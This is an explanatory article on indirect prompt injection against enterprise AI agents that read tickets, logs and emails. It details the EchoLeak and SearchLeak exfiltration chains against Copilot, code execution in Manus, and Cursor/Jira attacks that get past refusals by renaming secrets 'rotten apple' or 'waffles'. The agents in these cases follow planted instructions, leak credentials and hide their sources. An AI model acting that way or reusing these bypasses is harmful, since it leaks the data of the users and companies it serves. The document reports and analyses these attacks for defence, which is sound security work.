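# Hidden instructions and embedded secrets in the tickets, logs and emails that enterprise AI agents read

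## How tickets, logs and emails reach an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as searching a mailbox or running a command, to carry out a task. Companies connect agents to their help desks, mailboxes, error trackers and log stores so that staff can ask one question in plain words instead of searching several systems. The agent reads operational data from these systems, meaning the records a business produces as it runs, such as tickets, emails, logs, alerts, error reports and chat messages.

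This arrangement creates two security problems. First, people outside the company write some of the data, and an agent may follow instructions in it as though they came from a colleague. Second, the data contains secrets, meaning credentials such as passwords, API keys, access tokens and session cookies. Customers, staff and software left them there, and although nobody meant them to be collected, an agent can find them and pass them on.

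### A by-product nobody edits

Almost nobody writes operational data for a later reader. A single ticket may contain an angry paragraph, a stack trace (the list of functions a program was running when it failed) that the customer pasted in, a long encoded string from a configuration file, and nine replies from four people, each quoting the last. Atlassian's *Unable to create issue due to anonymous sender and no default reporter* includes a log line from Jira, the company's issue tracker. The line begins with a timestamp to the millisecond, a worker thread's name, a severity level and the name of a mail-handling component in programmers' notation. It then says in English that Jira rejected the message because the sender was anonymous. A similar line in Atlassian's *Issues are not getting created* includes the message ID of the rejected email. The sender's side normally generates that ID, so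 even an email that Jira rejects can leave a string from outside in the log.

Companies keep old records for audits, disputes and debugging, and integrations copy them from one system to the next. A line somebody pasted in a hurry can remain in several systems long after the problem it described has been resolved.

The messiness of tickets and logs makes it easier to hide a planted instruction, which is text an attacker puts into a record so that an agent will act on it. Tickets are already full of requests to reset or forward things, and logs are full of strings no person would recognise.

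### Writing to a company from outside

Outsiders can get text into these records without breaking in. Zendesk, whose help-desk software turns customers' messages into tickets, documents a setting that lets anybody submit a ticket without registering or confirming an email address. The public handbook of GitLab, a software company, lists "Anybody can submit tickets" as enabled in its own Zendesk. Customers can also email a Zendesk support address directly without signing in. Zendesk warns in *How to effectively prevent and block spam tickets received from anonymous users* that on an open set-up people can create tickets under any email address, without proper verification.

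Zendesk's new workflow keeps anonymous help centre requests suspended until the requester confirms their email address. This should cut spam, but it does much less to stop planted instructions, because attackers can confirm their own addresses. Blocking all strangers would leave a support desk of little use.

Outside text gets into logs by a less obvious path. A server that logs failed logins may well record the username someone typed, even if no such user exists. Applications often log the input that caused an error, and one experiment with planted instructions in cloud logs relies on this.

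### From the record to the model

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that carries a record to the model. The context is all the text a model receives at one moment. At the start it holds only the system prompt, which contains the developer's guidelines for the agent and a description of each tool. The agent software adds the user's request and sends the whole context to the model, which returns either a tool call or a final answer. If the model calls a tool, the software runs it, adds the result (the tool output) to the context, and sends the whole context to the model again. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. A ticket fetched in the second round is therefore normally still in the context in the fifth, when the model is deciding whether to send an email.

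Some tools fetch a record by its number. Others perform retrieval, searching stored documents for passages related to a request and adding them to the agent's context. An attacker can therefore get an email into the context by writing text that resembles a question users are likely to ask, even if the user doesn't know the email exists.

Many of these connections now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data sources. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The application that contains the model acts as the host and connects through clients to servers. Each server provides data, called resources, or functions the model can call, called tools. Developers want this because, without such a connection, an assistant told to fix a reported bug cannot see the Jira ticket that describes it, according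 to guidance from Defra, the UK's environment department. The MCP specification states that developers should build in consent and access controls, but that the protocol itself cannot enforce them.

### One email, followed to the end

Suppose a stranger signing as Paula Reyes emails an accounting software firm's support address to complain that an export fails. The email includes a stack trace and, near the bottom, a paragraph asking whoever handles the case to find an access key in another customer's ticket and include it in the reply.

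The help desk opens a ticket and copies the name and address from the email into the requester field. At this stage, nobody has checked that the named person wrote the email, but the ticket does record the claimed author in a separate field.

A support worker then passes the problem to the developers, who use a different system, and an integration copies the text across. (The support-ticket cases include attacks on the route from Zendesk to Jira.) The writer's name can be lost in the copying. In *Jira Comment User Sync to Zendesk* (Leroy-Beaulieu Castro, 2020), a user reports that every comment copied from Jira into Zendesk arrives under one account called "Jira Proxy", so nobody can tell who wrote it. The suggested remedy is a script that puts the author's name at the top of the comment's text.

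Email that goes straight into Jira can lose its author too. Jira needs a reporter for every issue. If the sender is unknown, an administrator can have Jira either create a user from the sender's address, which preserves the address, or file the message under an existing account called the default reporter. Atlassian suggests using a dummy account for this or a user who already has access to the project. An old Atlassian bug report shows that Jira was supposed to add the real sender's address to such issues but sometimes failed to. Atlassian's *Comment by reporter displayed as another user*, from April 2025, describes a worse case in the self-hosted Data Center edition. If two mail handlers collect from the same mailbox and the wrong one processes a message first, an outsider's comment appears under another user's name. Where the default reporter is an employee, Paula's words would appear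 under that employee's name. Atlassian treats this as a misconfiguration, and deleting the extra handler restores the proper author.

Next, a developer asks the agent to summarise the open export bugs and suggest a fix. The agent calls the tracker's tool, which returns each issue as structured text. In Choi and colleagues' similar email example, the mail service supplies the sender field, but the outsider controls every character of the subject and body. If a label showing who wrote the issue survives the copying, it is only a few characters next to Paula's paragraphs, and text inside the body can imitate it.

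MCP does little to help an agent identify who wrote the content it receives. The optional labels that its Python toolkit allows on returned content include the intended audience and a priority, but neither identifies the author. In March 2026, the maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that five proposals for new labels were open, including a draft proposal for trust and sensitivity labels. A working group that was just forming was to consider whether tool responses should have labels at all.

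The model then receives the system prompt, the developer's question, and Paula's email with its closing request as a single sequence of text. Only some configurations lose the author's name when copying between systems. But even if every system has preserved the name, it no longer constrains anything at this last step, because it is now just more text in that sequence.

### Why the model may follow it

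The next step may be indirect prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions placed in data it was only meant to read. The programmer and writer Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, where users persuade a chatbot to say something its maker forbids.

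Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Researchers had until then mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The paper showed that an attacker without access to the application can plant instructions in a source it will read, and demonstrated this against Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and applications the team built. Its taxonomy of delivery routes already included emails sent to an assistant that processes the mailbox. It also compared processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) build on this account in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, defining the attack as outside text influencing an agent beyond the authority granted to that text.

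Older technology had the same weakness and mostly got rid of it. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that telephone networks once carried control signals and voices on the same channel, so people could issue commands by whistling. A new standard in the 1980s stopped this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases have a comparable fix in parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets a user's input as a command.

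A language model has no obvious place to put such a fix. It processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one from all those so far. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that models therefore enforce no security boundary inside a prompt, and that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was. Willison (2025) similarly writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that once a model is processing tokens, it cannot take their source into account.

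Developers mark the source of each stretch of text with tags for its role (system, user, tool and so on), and they train models to give tool text no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models internally represent text according to its tags. They trained small classifiers on models' internal activations, using identical passages of web text in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then put tool tags around user messages from 200 real conversations. The models still represented these messages, which sounded like a user, as user text. Across four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, the classifiers assigned an average probability of 76–88% to "user" and never more than 20% to "tool".

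In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the attack worked 2% of the time when the planted command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly.

Still, models don't obey everything they read. In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, plain planted commands succeeded in at most 2% of attempts against every model but one, where they succeeded in 26%. The researchers attribute this resistance, which is fragile when the wording changes, to training on familiar attacks. Their probes cover only four models, though, and it remains unknown whether the largest commercial models have the same internal confusion.

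Some researchers want to build the boundary between instructions and data into the model itself. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) found no dedicated mechanism for this in any of nine leading models of the time, and neither better prompts nor fine-tuning separated the two reliably without making the models less useful. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the embedding of each data token (the list of numbers that represents it), so that the same word enters the model differently as data and as an instruction. Models altered this way separate the two better, and developers don't have to repeat the expensive first stage of training. The separation still falls some way short of what a parameterised query guarantees.

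### Instructions in, secrets out

Planted instructions can do harm even when no secret is involved, for example by getting a coding agent to run a command. An agent can also leak a secret without being attacked. Suppose a customer pastes an access token into a support case, and months later an employee asks the agent how the firm solved a similar problem. The agent retrieves the old case and repeats the token in its answer or writes it into a new ticket that more people can open.

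Paula's email combines the two. She cannot read other customers' tickets, but the agent can because it has an employee's permissions. If the agent follows her paragraph, it finds a key in another customer's ticket and puts it in its reply to her. David C compares this to a "confused deputy", the older security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into acting for them.

The reply here is the exfiltration channel, meaning any route by which data leaves for an attacker. Willison's examples include a request to a web address, an image that loads from the attacker's server and a link for the user to click, and he considers the options almost limitless. Cato Networks (2025), a security company that sells controls for this kind of traffic, demonstrated an attack much like Paula's on Atlassian's MCP server, in which the outsider's own ticket both delivered the instructions and returned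 the data.

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a dangerous combination in an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Commenting on the Cato demonstration in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, he called it a classic instance. The Model Context Protocol maintainers have adopted the idea and add that the risk depends on the whole session, since users routinely combine tools from several servers. Whether a tool that searches email is safe depends on what else the agent can do. Their example combines a calendar server, an event description written by an attacker and a tool that runs code on the user's machine.

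Removing any one of the three should stop this kind of theft, but that is difficult in support work because a help desk can supply all three on its own. It holds strangers' messages and other customers' records, and it can send replies. The trifecta also covers only theft. An agent that can run commands freely may do damage after reading a single hostile ticket, even if there is nothing worth stealing.

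## An email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak files

Paula's email is invented, but in January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, reported a real flaw of the same kind to Microsoft. A stranger could email an employee of a company that used Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Copilot would later send some of the company's private data to the stranger's server. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Aim Labs called the flaw EchoLeak. It is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, and Truesec's *Novel Cyber Attack Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

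Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for a company's staff. When an employee asks a question, it searches their mailbox and OneDrive files, the company's internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats, and puts whatever seems related into the context of a language model. The model, at that time OpenAI's GPT-4, then writes the answer. Outsiders can't open Copilot, but they can send email to the mailboxes it searches.

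EchoLeak is usually called "zero-click", which is a slight exaggeration because the employee still had to use Copilot. Any ordinary question was enough, though, if Copilot retrieved the email while answering it.

### Past the filters, one at a time

Microsoft had several controls to stop an outsider's email from making Copilot send data to an outside server. Aim Labs' own account, by researcher Itay Ravia, explains how the attack got past each one.

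The first was a guardrail classifier, a separate model or filter meant to catch planted instructions before they reached Copilot's language model. The researchers worded their instructions as if for the person receiving the email and never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot, and the classifier let the email through. Ravia argues that such emails are inherently hard to detect, because the text could easily pass for instructions to a colleague, and that developers have too few good examples of real attacks to train on. Aim Security sold its own guardrail, which the same account recommends, so his remarks on the weakness of existing products deserve some scepticism.

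The attack then needed a way to send the data out. Only employees see Copilot's answers, but those answers can contain links, and a web address can carry data to the server that receives the request. The email contained instructions for the model to put the most sensitive information in its context into such an address. Microsoft had foreseen this and removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers.

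Copilot writes those answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting. A Markdown link usually has the address right next to its text, but a reference-style link puts the address on a separate line and uses a label to connect the two. Microsoft's filter removed the usual kind of link but missed reference-style ones.

Somebody has to click a link, but a browser fetches an image as soon as it appears on the page. Markdown's notation for images is almost the same as its notation for links, and the reference style got images past the filter too. The employee's browser would now send the data out while trying to load a picture.

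A further control, called a content security policy, blocked this request. The policy lists the domains from which a page may load images, and the attacker's server wasn't on Microsoft's list. But the list had about thirty entries, and the researchers searched it for a service that would forward a request. They found one on SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Then they found one on Teams that needed no invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, as the policy allowed. Because the policy restricts only the browser, it didn't stop a Teams server from then fetching the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data.

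Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer, which might have led the employee to the strange email. But the planted instructions told the "recipient" never to refer to the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not name it as a source.

The attack could take anything in Copilot's context, which held less than the whole mailbox. The context included the conversation so far, the files and emails Copilot had fetched, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. If a user had asked about parental leave, the attack would presumably have exposed whatever Copilot had found about leave, along with anything sensitive from earlier in the conversation.

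### The fix, and a quarrel about a name

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, according to Information Security Buzz, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs held back the details until then, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported them on June 11. Aim Labs knew of no affected customers and says Microsoft confirmed there were none.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a later academic case study of the flaw by two researchers at George Washington University, who didn't discover it themselves. Its timeline credits Aim Labs with the disclosure. The timeline also records that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, but it cites Aim Labs for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

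Ravia calls the central trick an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. He thinks a precise name helps people build precise defences. For example, once programmers had distinguished stack overflows from other buffer overflows, they could develop a specific protection against them. Willison considers the pattern ordinary prompt injection, and doubts that it is new or needs its own term.

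Willison seems right that the underlying weakness is old. Ravia's narrower description is still useful for designing a defence, because it suggests a rule that software outside the model could enforce: text from outside the company should not influence data from inside it. Reddy and Gujral propose something similar called provenance-based access control, where permission to use data depends on the source of the text containing the request. They also recommend separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt, improving input and output filters, and tightening the content security policy.

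This attack chain would have failed if the filter had recognized every form of Markdown link, or if the list of allowed image domains had excluded services that fetch URLs for anyone. Both fixes take little work compared with provenance tracking, but each depends on the vendor anticipating every unusual route, and Aim Labs reported several chains to Microsoft.

Other vendors have made the same mistake with trusted domains. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack on Superhuman's assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a planted email caused the assistant to send material from dozens of other emails, some of it financial, legal and medical, to an attacker's Google Form. Superhuman allowed images from Google's documents domain, where a form can store data sent in an image request. Superhuman has since issued a fix.

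### How one email surfaces among thousands

The attack works only if Copilot reads the email. A mailbox may hold thousands of messages, and a retrieval system passes only a few of them to the model for each question.

Most such systems choose with an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system computes a vector for every stored document in advance and another for the question when it arrives. It then scores each document d against the question q, usually by cosine similarity:

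sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match. The system passes on only the k documents with the highest scores, a step called top-k selection. If k is 5, a planted email is selected as long as no more than four genuine messages score higher. A larger mailbox makes this less likely only because it may contain more close matches.

A short email has a single vector, so the system retrieves it only for questions close to that vector. Ravia's remedy is "RAG spraying", named after retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering questions from retrieved documents. An attacker can send many emails on different subjects, or one very long email, which the system may split into chunks and score separately. Aim Labs sent one long email divided into sections. Each section contained the same instructions, under a heading that presented it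 as the complete guide to some staff matter, such as onboarding or leave of absence. If an employee asked about any of these subjects, Copilot was likely to retrieve one of the chunks.

Aim Labs had considered swapping or adding random characters in copies of a text, which should change each copy's vector a lot but leave it readable to a language model. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy could fall to 0.7, lower than the score for a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. An attacker could use such copies to cover more subjects, but would have to know which embedding model the target uses. Aim Labs didn't know Copilot's, and wasn't certain that Copilot searches by vectors at all. The plain headings still worked for questions on "various topics", though Aim Labs doesn't say how often.

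Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, did measure rates. They complain that most earlier experiments assumed the model had already received the planted text, for instance by having the user ask about the latest email. To study retrieval itself, they split a planted document into an attack fragment, which contains the instructions, and a trigger fragment, a few tokens at the front that serve only to get the document retrieved.

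Their attacker can add one document to a collection but can't see the others. The attacker can send text to the embedding model and get vectors back, as any paying customer can, but can't look inside it. Trying every ten-token trigger would take far too long, so the researchers adapted an older search technique, the cross-entropy method. Their program draws 5,000 random triggers and scores each by how close it brings the whole document to a chosen question. It keeps the best fifth and makes the tokens in those triggers more likely in the next draw. After 30 rounds, the draws concentrate on triggers that score well. The search needs at most 150,000 calls to the embedding model, which cost $0.21 per question with one of OpenAI's models.

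The researchers tested this on 11 public collections of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, with 100 questions for each. Triggers of three tokens put the planted document in the top five results for 28% of questions on average. Five tokens raised this to 63%, and ten tokens to 94%. The attack achieved close to perfect retrieval on all eight embedding models they tested, including large commercial ones.

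Large collections were no safer than small ones. Competition, which Chang and colleagues define as the score of the fifth-best genuine document, made the attack harder. In a collection of web passages called MS MARCO, that score averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. A company whose files contain many close answers to a question is therefore better protected on that question than one with a single outdated page about it.

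Planted text without a trigger never reached the top five in this experiment. The paper concludes that retrieval is the bottleneck for such attacks, but this finding is not very reassuring.

The text was a generic order to answer "Yes", unrelated to the questions. In a separate test with one older embedding model, the team planted false passages on the subject of the question, again without a trigger. These reached the top five for 46% to 100% of questions, depending on the collection. Aim Labs' headings were also on the subject, so an attacker who can guess what staff will ask about may not need an optimised trigger.

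The optimised version also depends on the attacker making a good guess about the embedding model. Triggers built on a small Qwen model worked for only 10% of questions against OpenAI's model, but triggers built on OpenAI's model worked for an average of 74% across the models tested.

### The test on Enron mailboxes

Chang and colleagues then ran the attack from start to finish on a public archive of real business email from the energy company Enron. They chose a user who had sent and received a lot of mail and had Claude Sonnet 4 write ten questions from that mail, such as how the firm confirms deals with brokers. For each question, they planted one email. The agent ran on GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini and could search the mail, send messages, list contacts and run Python code. In a second setup, several agents divided the work, with one reading email and another running code.

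The most effective planted emails opened with both an optimised trigger and the user's question. The table gives their attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted), averaged over five repeats.

| Attacker's aim | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Email a phishing link to all the user's contacts | 98% | 84% |
| Add a phishing link to an email the user requested | 84% | 74% |
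| Copy the planted instructions into that email, so that they spread | 18% | 64% |
| Give a fixed false answer | 16% | 4% |
| Run a script that steals a login key, one agent | 2% | 22% |
| Run the same kind of script, several agents | 80% | 36% |

The login key in the last two rows is an SSH key, which lets its holder log in to other machines. GPT-4o almost never ran the script when it worked alone, but ran it in four out of five attempts when several agents shared the job. The researchers suggest that the agent running the code trusted a script from another agent and never saw the email it came from. They didn't test that explanation, and the wording of the planted email also differed slightly between the single-agent and multi-agent tests.

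The optimised trigger helped less here than it did on the 11 collections. Copying the user's question to the top of the email put the email in the top five results every time, except in the test of self-spreading instructions, where this worked 56% of the time with GPT-4o and 63% with GPT-4o-mini. The high retrieval rates are more impressive because agents often rewrote the question before searching. But in every case the attacker knew the user's exact question in advance, whereas a real attacker would have to guess the subject.

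The team tried three defences at the retrieval stage. Rephrasing the user's question reduced the attack's success by less than 10 percentage points on most collections, and not at all once the attacker had prepared for several phrasings. A filter for unnatural text could detect the triggers until the researchers repeated the planted text, which made it score as more predictable than genuine documents. Masking random words made almost no difference. Chang and colleagues didn't test systems that combine vectors with other kinds of search or re-rank the results with a second model, which they acknowledge might weaken the attack. They also didn't put a guardrail classifier in front of the agent. In their emails, they claimed that every other document was poisoned, which is much cruder than Aim Labs' wording and perhaps easier to catch.

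GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones can be much harder to fool. For *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) invited the public to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none got the file.

However, his assistant had some help. Its instructions told it not to reveal credentials in response to anything in an email, and not to reply to emails, although it could. After about 500 emails, it noted in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. Obvious attacks also made it more cautious with other emails in the same batch, until Irarrázaval gave each email a fresh context. An office assistant that receives one hostile message among thousands of ordinary ones gets no such warning. The test left Irarrázaval less worried about prompt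 injection, but he credits much of the result to the model and suspects that smaller models would do worse.

### SearchLeak, a year later

In June 2026 the security company Varonis published SearchLeak, another way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) is a separate flaw from EchoLeak and needs one click from the victim.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that uses a link to Copilot's search page on a genuine Microsoft domain. The page takes the user's search query from the web address, and Copilot followed instructions in that query as well as searching for it. Because the instructions arrived where the employee's own request would normally go, the attacker didn't need to plant an email and get Copilot to retrieve it. The attacker could also tell Copilot what to look for. In Varonis' example, Copilot found an email and wrote its subject line,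 which might contain a security code, into the address of an image.

Microsoft also tried to prevent this by wrapping Copilot's output in tags that make a browser show code as plain text, so that no image would load. But it added the tags only when the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the tags were added.

The request then left through Bing, whose search-by-image service fetches a picture from any address it receives. Bing was a permitted image domain, and had also been on the list Aim Labs published in 2025. Closing the Teams route had left the general weakness in place. Varonis now advises companies to treat any permitted domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible exfiltration channel, and to clean an assistant's output as the browser displays it. If Microsoft had followed the first piece of advice in 2024,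 it would have stopped EchoLeak's image from reaching the attacker.

Microsoft has patched SearchLeak, which it rated critical. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) points out that the numerical scores were lower, at 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. SearchLeak probably scored below EchoLeak's 9.3 partly because it requires a click.

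### Manus and the late warning

A test reported in October 2026 targeted Manus, a general-purpose agent that users can connect to Gmail, and involved no leaked data. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* recounts how Salt Labs, a security research team, first sent an email with a hidden instruction. Manus flagged it to the user as malicious. But the researchers concluded from the agent's behaviour that it had begun to follow the instruction before a security mechanism interrupted it.

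They therefore looked for an instruction that the mechanism wouldn't detect in time. After trying other encodings, they used JSFuck, an obscure way of writing JavaScript with only a handful of different characters. The result looks like gibberish but is a working program, and the easiest way to find out what it means is to run it. Manus apparently set out to decode the email and, in doing so, ran the code on the server where the agent was working, before the user received the warning.

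The code was a harmless test statement, and the report doesn't say how much an attacker could have reached from that server. Salt Labs disclosed the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works. A better classifier might have caught this encoding, but the more serious fault was that the alert came after the code had run. A late alert can help with the clean-up, but blocking the system from running anything that came from an email would have stopped the attack even if the classifier missed it.

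## Support tickets that made AI assistants give away secrets

A rule against running anything that came from an email is harder to apply once the email has become a support ticket. The ticket sits in a queue with bugs that colleagues have reported, and somebody at the company has the job of acting on it. In August 2025, Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* described how a developer could give such a ticket to a coding agent, which then found a login token in the source code and sent it to an outside server.

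This attack was a demonstration by researchers at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. Other security firms published three similar demonstrations in 2025 and 2026. None of the teams reported a theft from a real company. In the Salesloft Drift theft of 2025, thieves took credentials from real support cases, but not by planting instructions for an agent.

### From a support address to a code editor

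The agent was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in language model that can search a project's files, run commands and make web requests. Developers can connect it to Jira through an MCP server and ask it to summarise their tickets or deal with one. Many companies automatically copy tickets from Zendesk into Jira, so a stranger's email can reach Cursor by the same path as Paula's.

Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) credits the attack to Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs and lists three conditions for it. These amount to Willison's lethal trifecta, with a tool for each part. An MCP tool read the untrusted text, and Cursor's built-in tools read the files and made the web request.

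Anyone who checks an agent by reviewing only its MCP servers could miss this attack. Snyk's free scanner, which looks for dangerous combinations of tools, at first examined only servers that users had installed. It would have missed the attack until Snyk Labs extended it to cover Cursor's built-in tools. A security team could easily have missed it too if the only connection it found was to the company's own Jira.

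Zenity calls the attack "0click", but the term is as loose here as it was for EchoLeak. The developer has to ask Cursor to handle the ticket, although that is an ordinary part of the job.

### Apples instead of API keys

Simakov's first ticket asked for API keys from the project's source code repository. Cursor refused, telling the developer that the request went against good security practice. In its visible reasoning, it wrote that it should not search for sensitive data and expose it. Simakov then reworded the ticket to avoid the term "API key", and Cursor complied.

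Willison (2025), in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*, describes the version that worked. The ticket looked like a bug report and contained a long encoded string, labelled as the value of an exception (the error a program raises when it can't continue normally). The string decoded to an explanation that the bug came from a "rotten apple" in the repository, with an apple defined as a long string starting with certain characters. It also contained instructions for the reader to look up more information about the problem on a website, with the apple included in the web address.

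The encoding was base64, which represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Programs use it often, so a block of it in an error report looks normal, and a support worker skimming the ticket can't read it. It would also get past a filter that searches for suspicious phrases without decoding the text. The label gave Cursor a reason to decode the string, because an error value is an obvious place to start when fixing a bug. According to Willison, Cursor did this automatically. The attack then only required Cursor to read the decoded text and accept it as true, but when Salt Labs later exploited the same tendency in Manus, the decoding itself ran the attacker's code.

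Calling the secret a "rotten apple" got around the refusal. Models such as Claude often refuse to steal API keys, but they first have to recognise that they are being asked to. A request to find a rotten apple contains none of the words that usually appear in such requests. The phrase sounds odd, but programmers give things odd names, and the rest of the ticket was about troubleshooting.

Cursor couldn't identify the secret from the made-up name "apple" alone, so Simakov described how the secret begins. She was after a JSON web token (JWT), a credential that many web services issue when somebody logs in. A JWT starts with a header in JSON, a common data format, and the header starts with a curly bracket and a quotation mark. Base64 encoding turns this opening into the same three characters in practically every JWT. An attacker who has never seen the repository can therefore describe the token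 precisely enough for a simple text search to find it.

A defender could also use this regularity by having software check outgoing requests for those three characters. The software would not need to analyze the ticket, but an attacker might respond by telling the agent to encode the token again before sending it.

The planted instructions also specified what Cursor should tell the developer afterwards. If the website responded normally, Cursor was to say only that a timeout problem had been fixed. The developer would get a believable answer to the original request and probably close the ticket.

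Neither account gives an attack success rate. Willison says that Cursor follows the instructions "at least some of the time". A low rate might be enough, since an attacker can try again by sending another email. But failed attempts carry some risk, because a developer who sees Cursor refuse a ticket on security grounds may well report it.

### What auto-run changed

Cursor normally requires the developer to approve each tool call, but in auto-run mode it runs them without approval. Zenity Labs describes this as a common configuration because approving every call is exhausting. The repository test used auto-run, so Cursor sent the token without anyone's approval.

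In a second test, Simakov targeted credentials outside the repository. She put dummy keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in the file on her own machine where Amazon's tools normally store them. She also turned on Cursor's External-File Protection setting, but found it didn't stop the agent from reading files elsewhere on the machine.

Cursor rejected several of her attempts, citing security each time. The one that worked called the keys "waffles" and never named the file. It gave the first letters of the folder, the file and the key, and left Cursor to search for matches. Cursor found the keys in the local folders and prepared a web request with both of them in the address. Auto-run was off at this point as a precaution, so the request waited for approval. Simakov writes that with auto-run on, the keys would have been sent automatically.

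Cursor followed the instructions in both tests, so auto-run was not the cause. In the second test, it had already found the keys and written the address before the developer could refuse the request. A real developer might not have refused, because the request was for a page that supposedly explained the bug, and the only sign of trouble was a long string at the end of the page's address.

Zenity Labs recommends disabling auto-run by default and, where a company allows it, restricting the agent to an approved list of commands. In these tests, a list that excluded web requests to unknown sites would have stopped the agent from sending the secret out that way. But Simakov had another way to get the secret out, because Cursor could use the Jira connection to post it as a comment on the ticket. An approved list would probably allow commenting on tickets, since developers connect Jira partly for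 that purpose. If the company copies Jira comments back to Zendesk, the secret may then reach the outsider who sent the email.

### Cursor's reply

Zenity reported the attack to Cursor on June 27, 2025. Cursor replied three days later, calling it "a known issue" and saying that MCP servers connected to untrusted data were a serious risk. It advised users to review each server before installing it and to use only those that access trusted content. It also suggested using a .cursorignore file, which lists files the agent should not read. In the reply as Zenity published it, Cursor did not promise to change its product.

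As Willison points out, this advice is meant to remove untrusted text from the trifecta, which is difficult because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model. In the Jira case, for example, a company can review its Jira server, find that it works correctly, and still receive a stranger's instructions through it. To follow the advice, the company would have to stop copying customers' tickets into Jira or keep the agent out of any project that contains them.

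The .cursorignore file is more practical for secrets in known places, although Zenity Labs calls it a best-effort control, not a guarantee. Keeping live tokens out of the repository would have stopped the first test, whatever Cursor did. The second test is harder to stop this way because developers who work with AWS often need keys on their machines.

### A reply the attacker is allowed to read

Simakov's comment on the ticket leaks data through the company's own help desk, which is designed to show replies to the person who opened the ticket. The attacker can then read the stolen data by logging in as a customer or opening an email, without running a server. A list of permitted domains like Microsoft's can block a web request to an attacker's server, but it would have no effect on a ticket comment.

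*PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) describes Cato's June 2025 attack on Atlassian's MCP server. Cato submitted a ticket with planted instructions to Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk product. A support engineer then processed the ticket with Claude Sonnet, which had access to the company's data through the MCP server Atlassian had launched a month earlier. Acting with the engineer's permissions, the assistant followed the instructions, collected internal data that no customer should see and wrote it into the ticket.

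The outsider never connected to the MCP server. Waizel and colleagues describe the engineer as a proxy and call the technique "Living off AI", apparently after "living off the land", which means attacking a company with tools it already has. A bot or an automatic integration that summarises every new ticket could also act as the proxy, and the attack would then start without anyone opening the ticket.

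The researchers searched Google for Atlassian service portals to show how many targets there might be, and found many. This is weak evidence of how many companies are vulnerable, because the attack only works if someone at the company uses an agent with enough access. The researchers also don't report how often the attack worked.

Waizel and colleagues also describe a longer attack that they did not demonstrate. An attacker takes over a business partner's email account and submits a feature request. When a product manager uses an AI template to answer it, instructions hidden in the request make the AI add a comment to every open Jira issue, with a link to what looks like an internal document. The next day a tester clicks the link, finds nothing useful and closes the page, but it has already installed malware. That last step would take much more than hidden instructions, since opening a web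 page doesn't normally install anything. The earlier steps are more plausible, because an agent that can write to tickets can show an attacker's link to the whole team in a place where they expect messages from colleagues.

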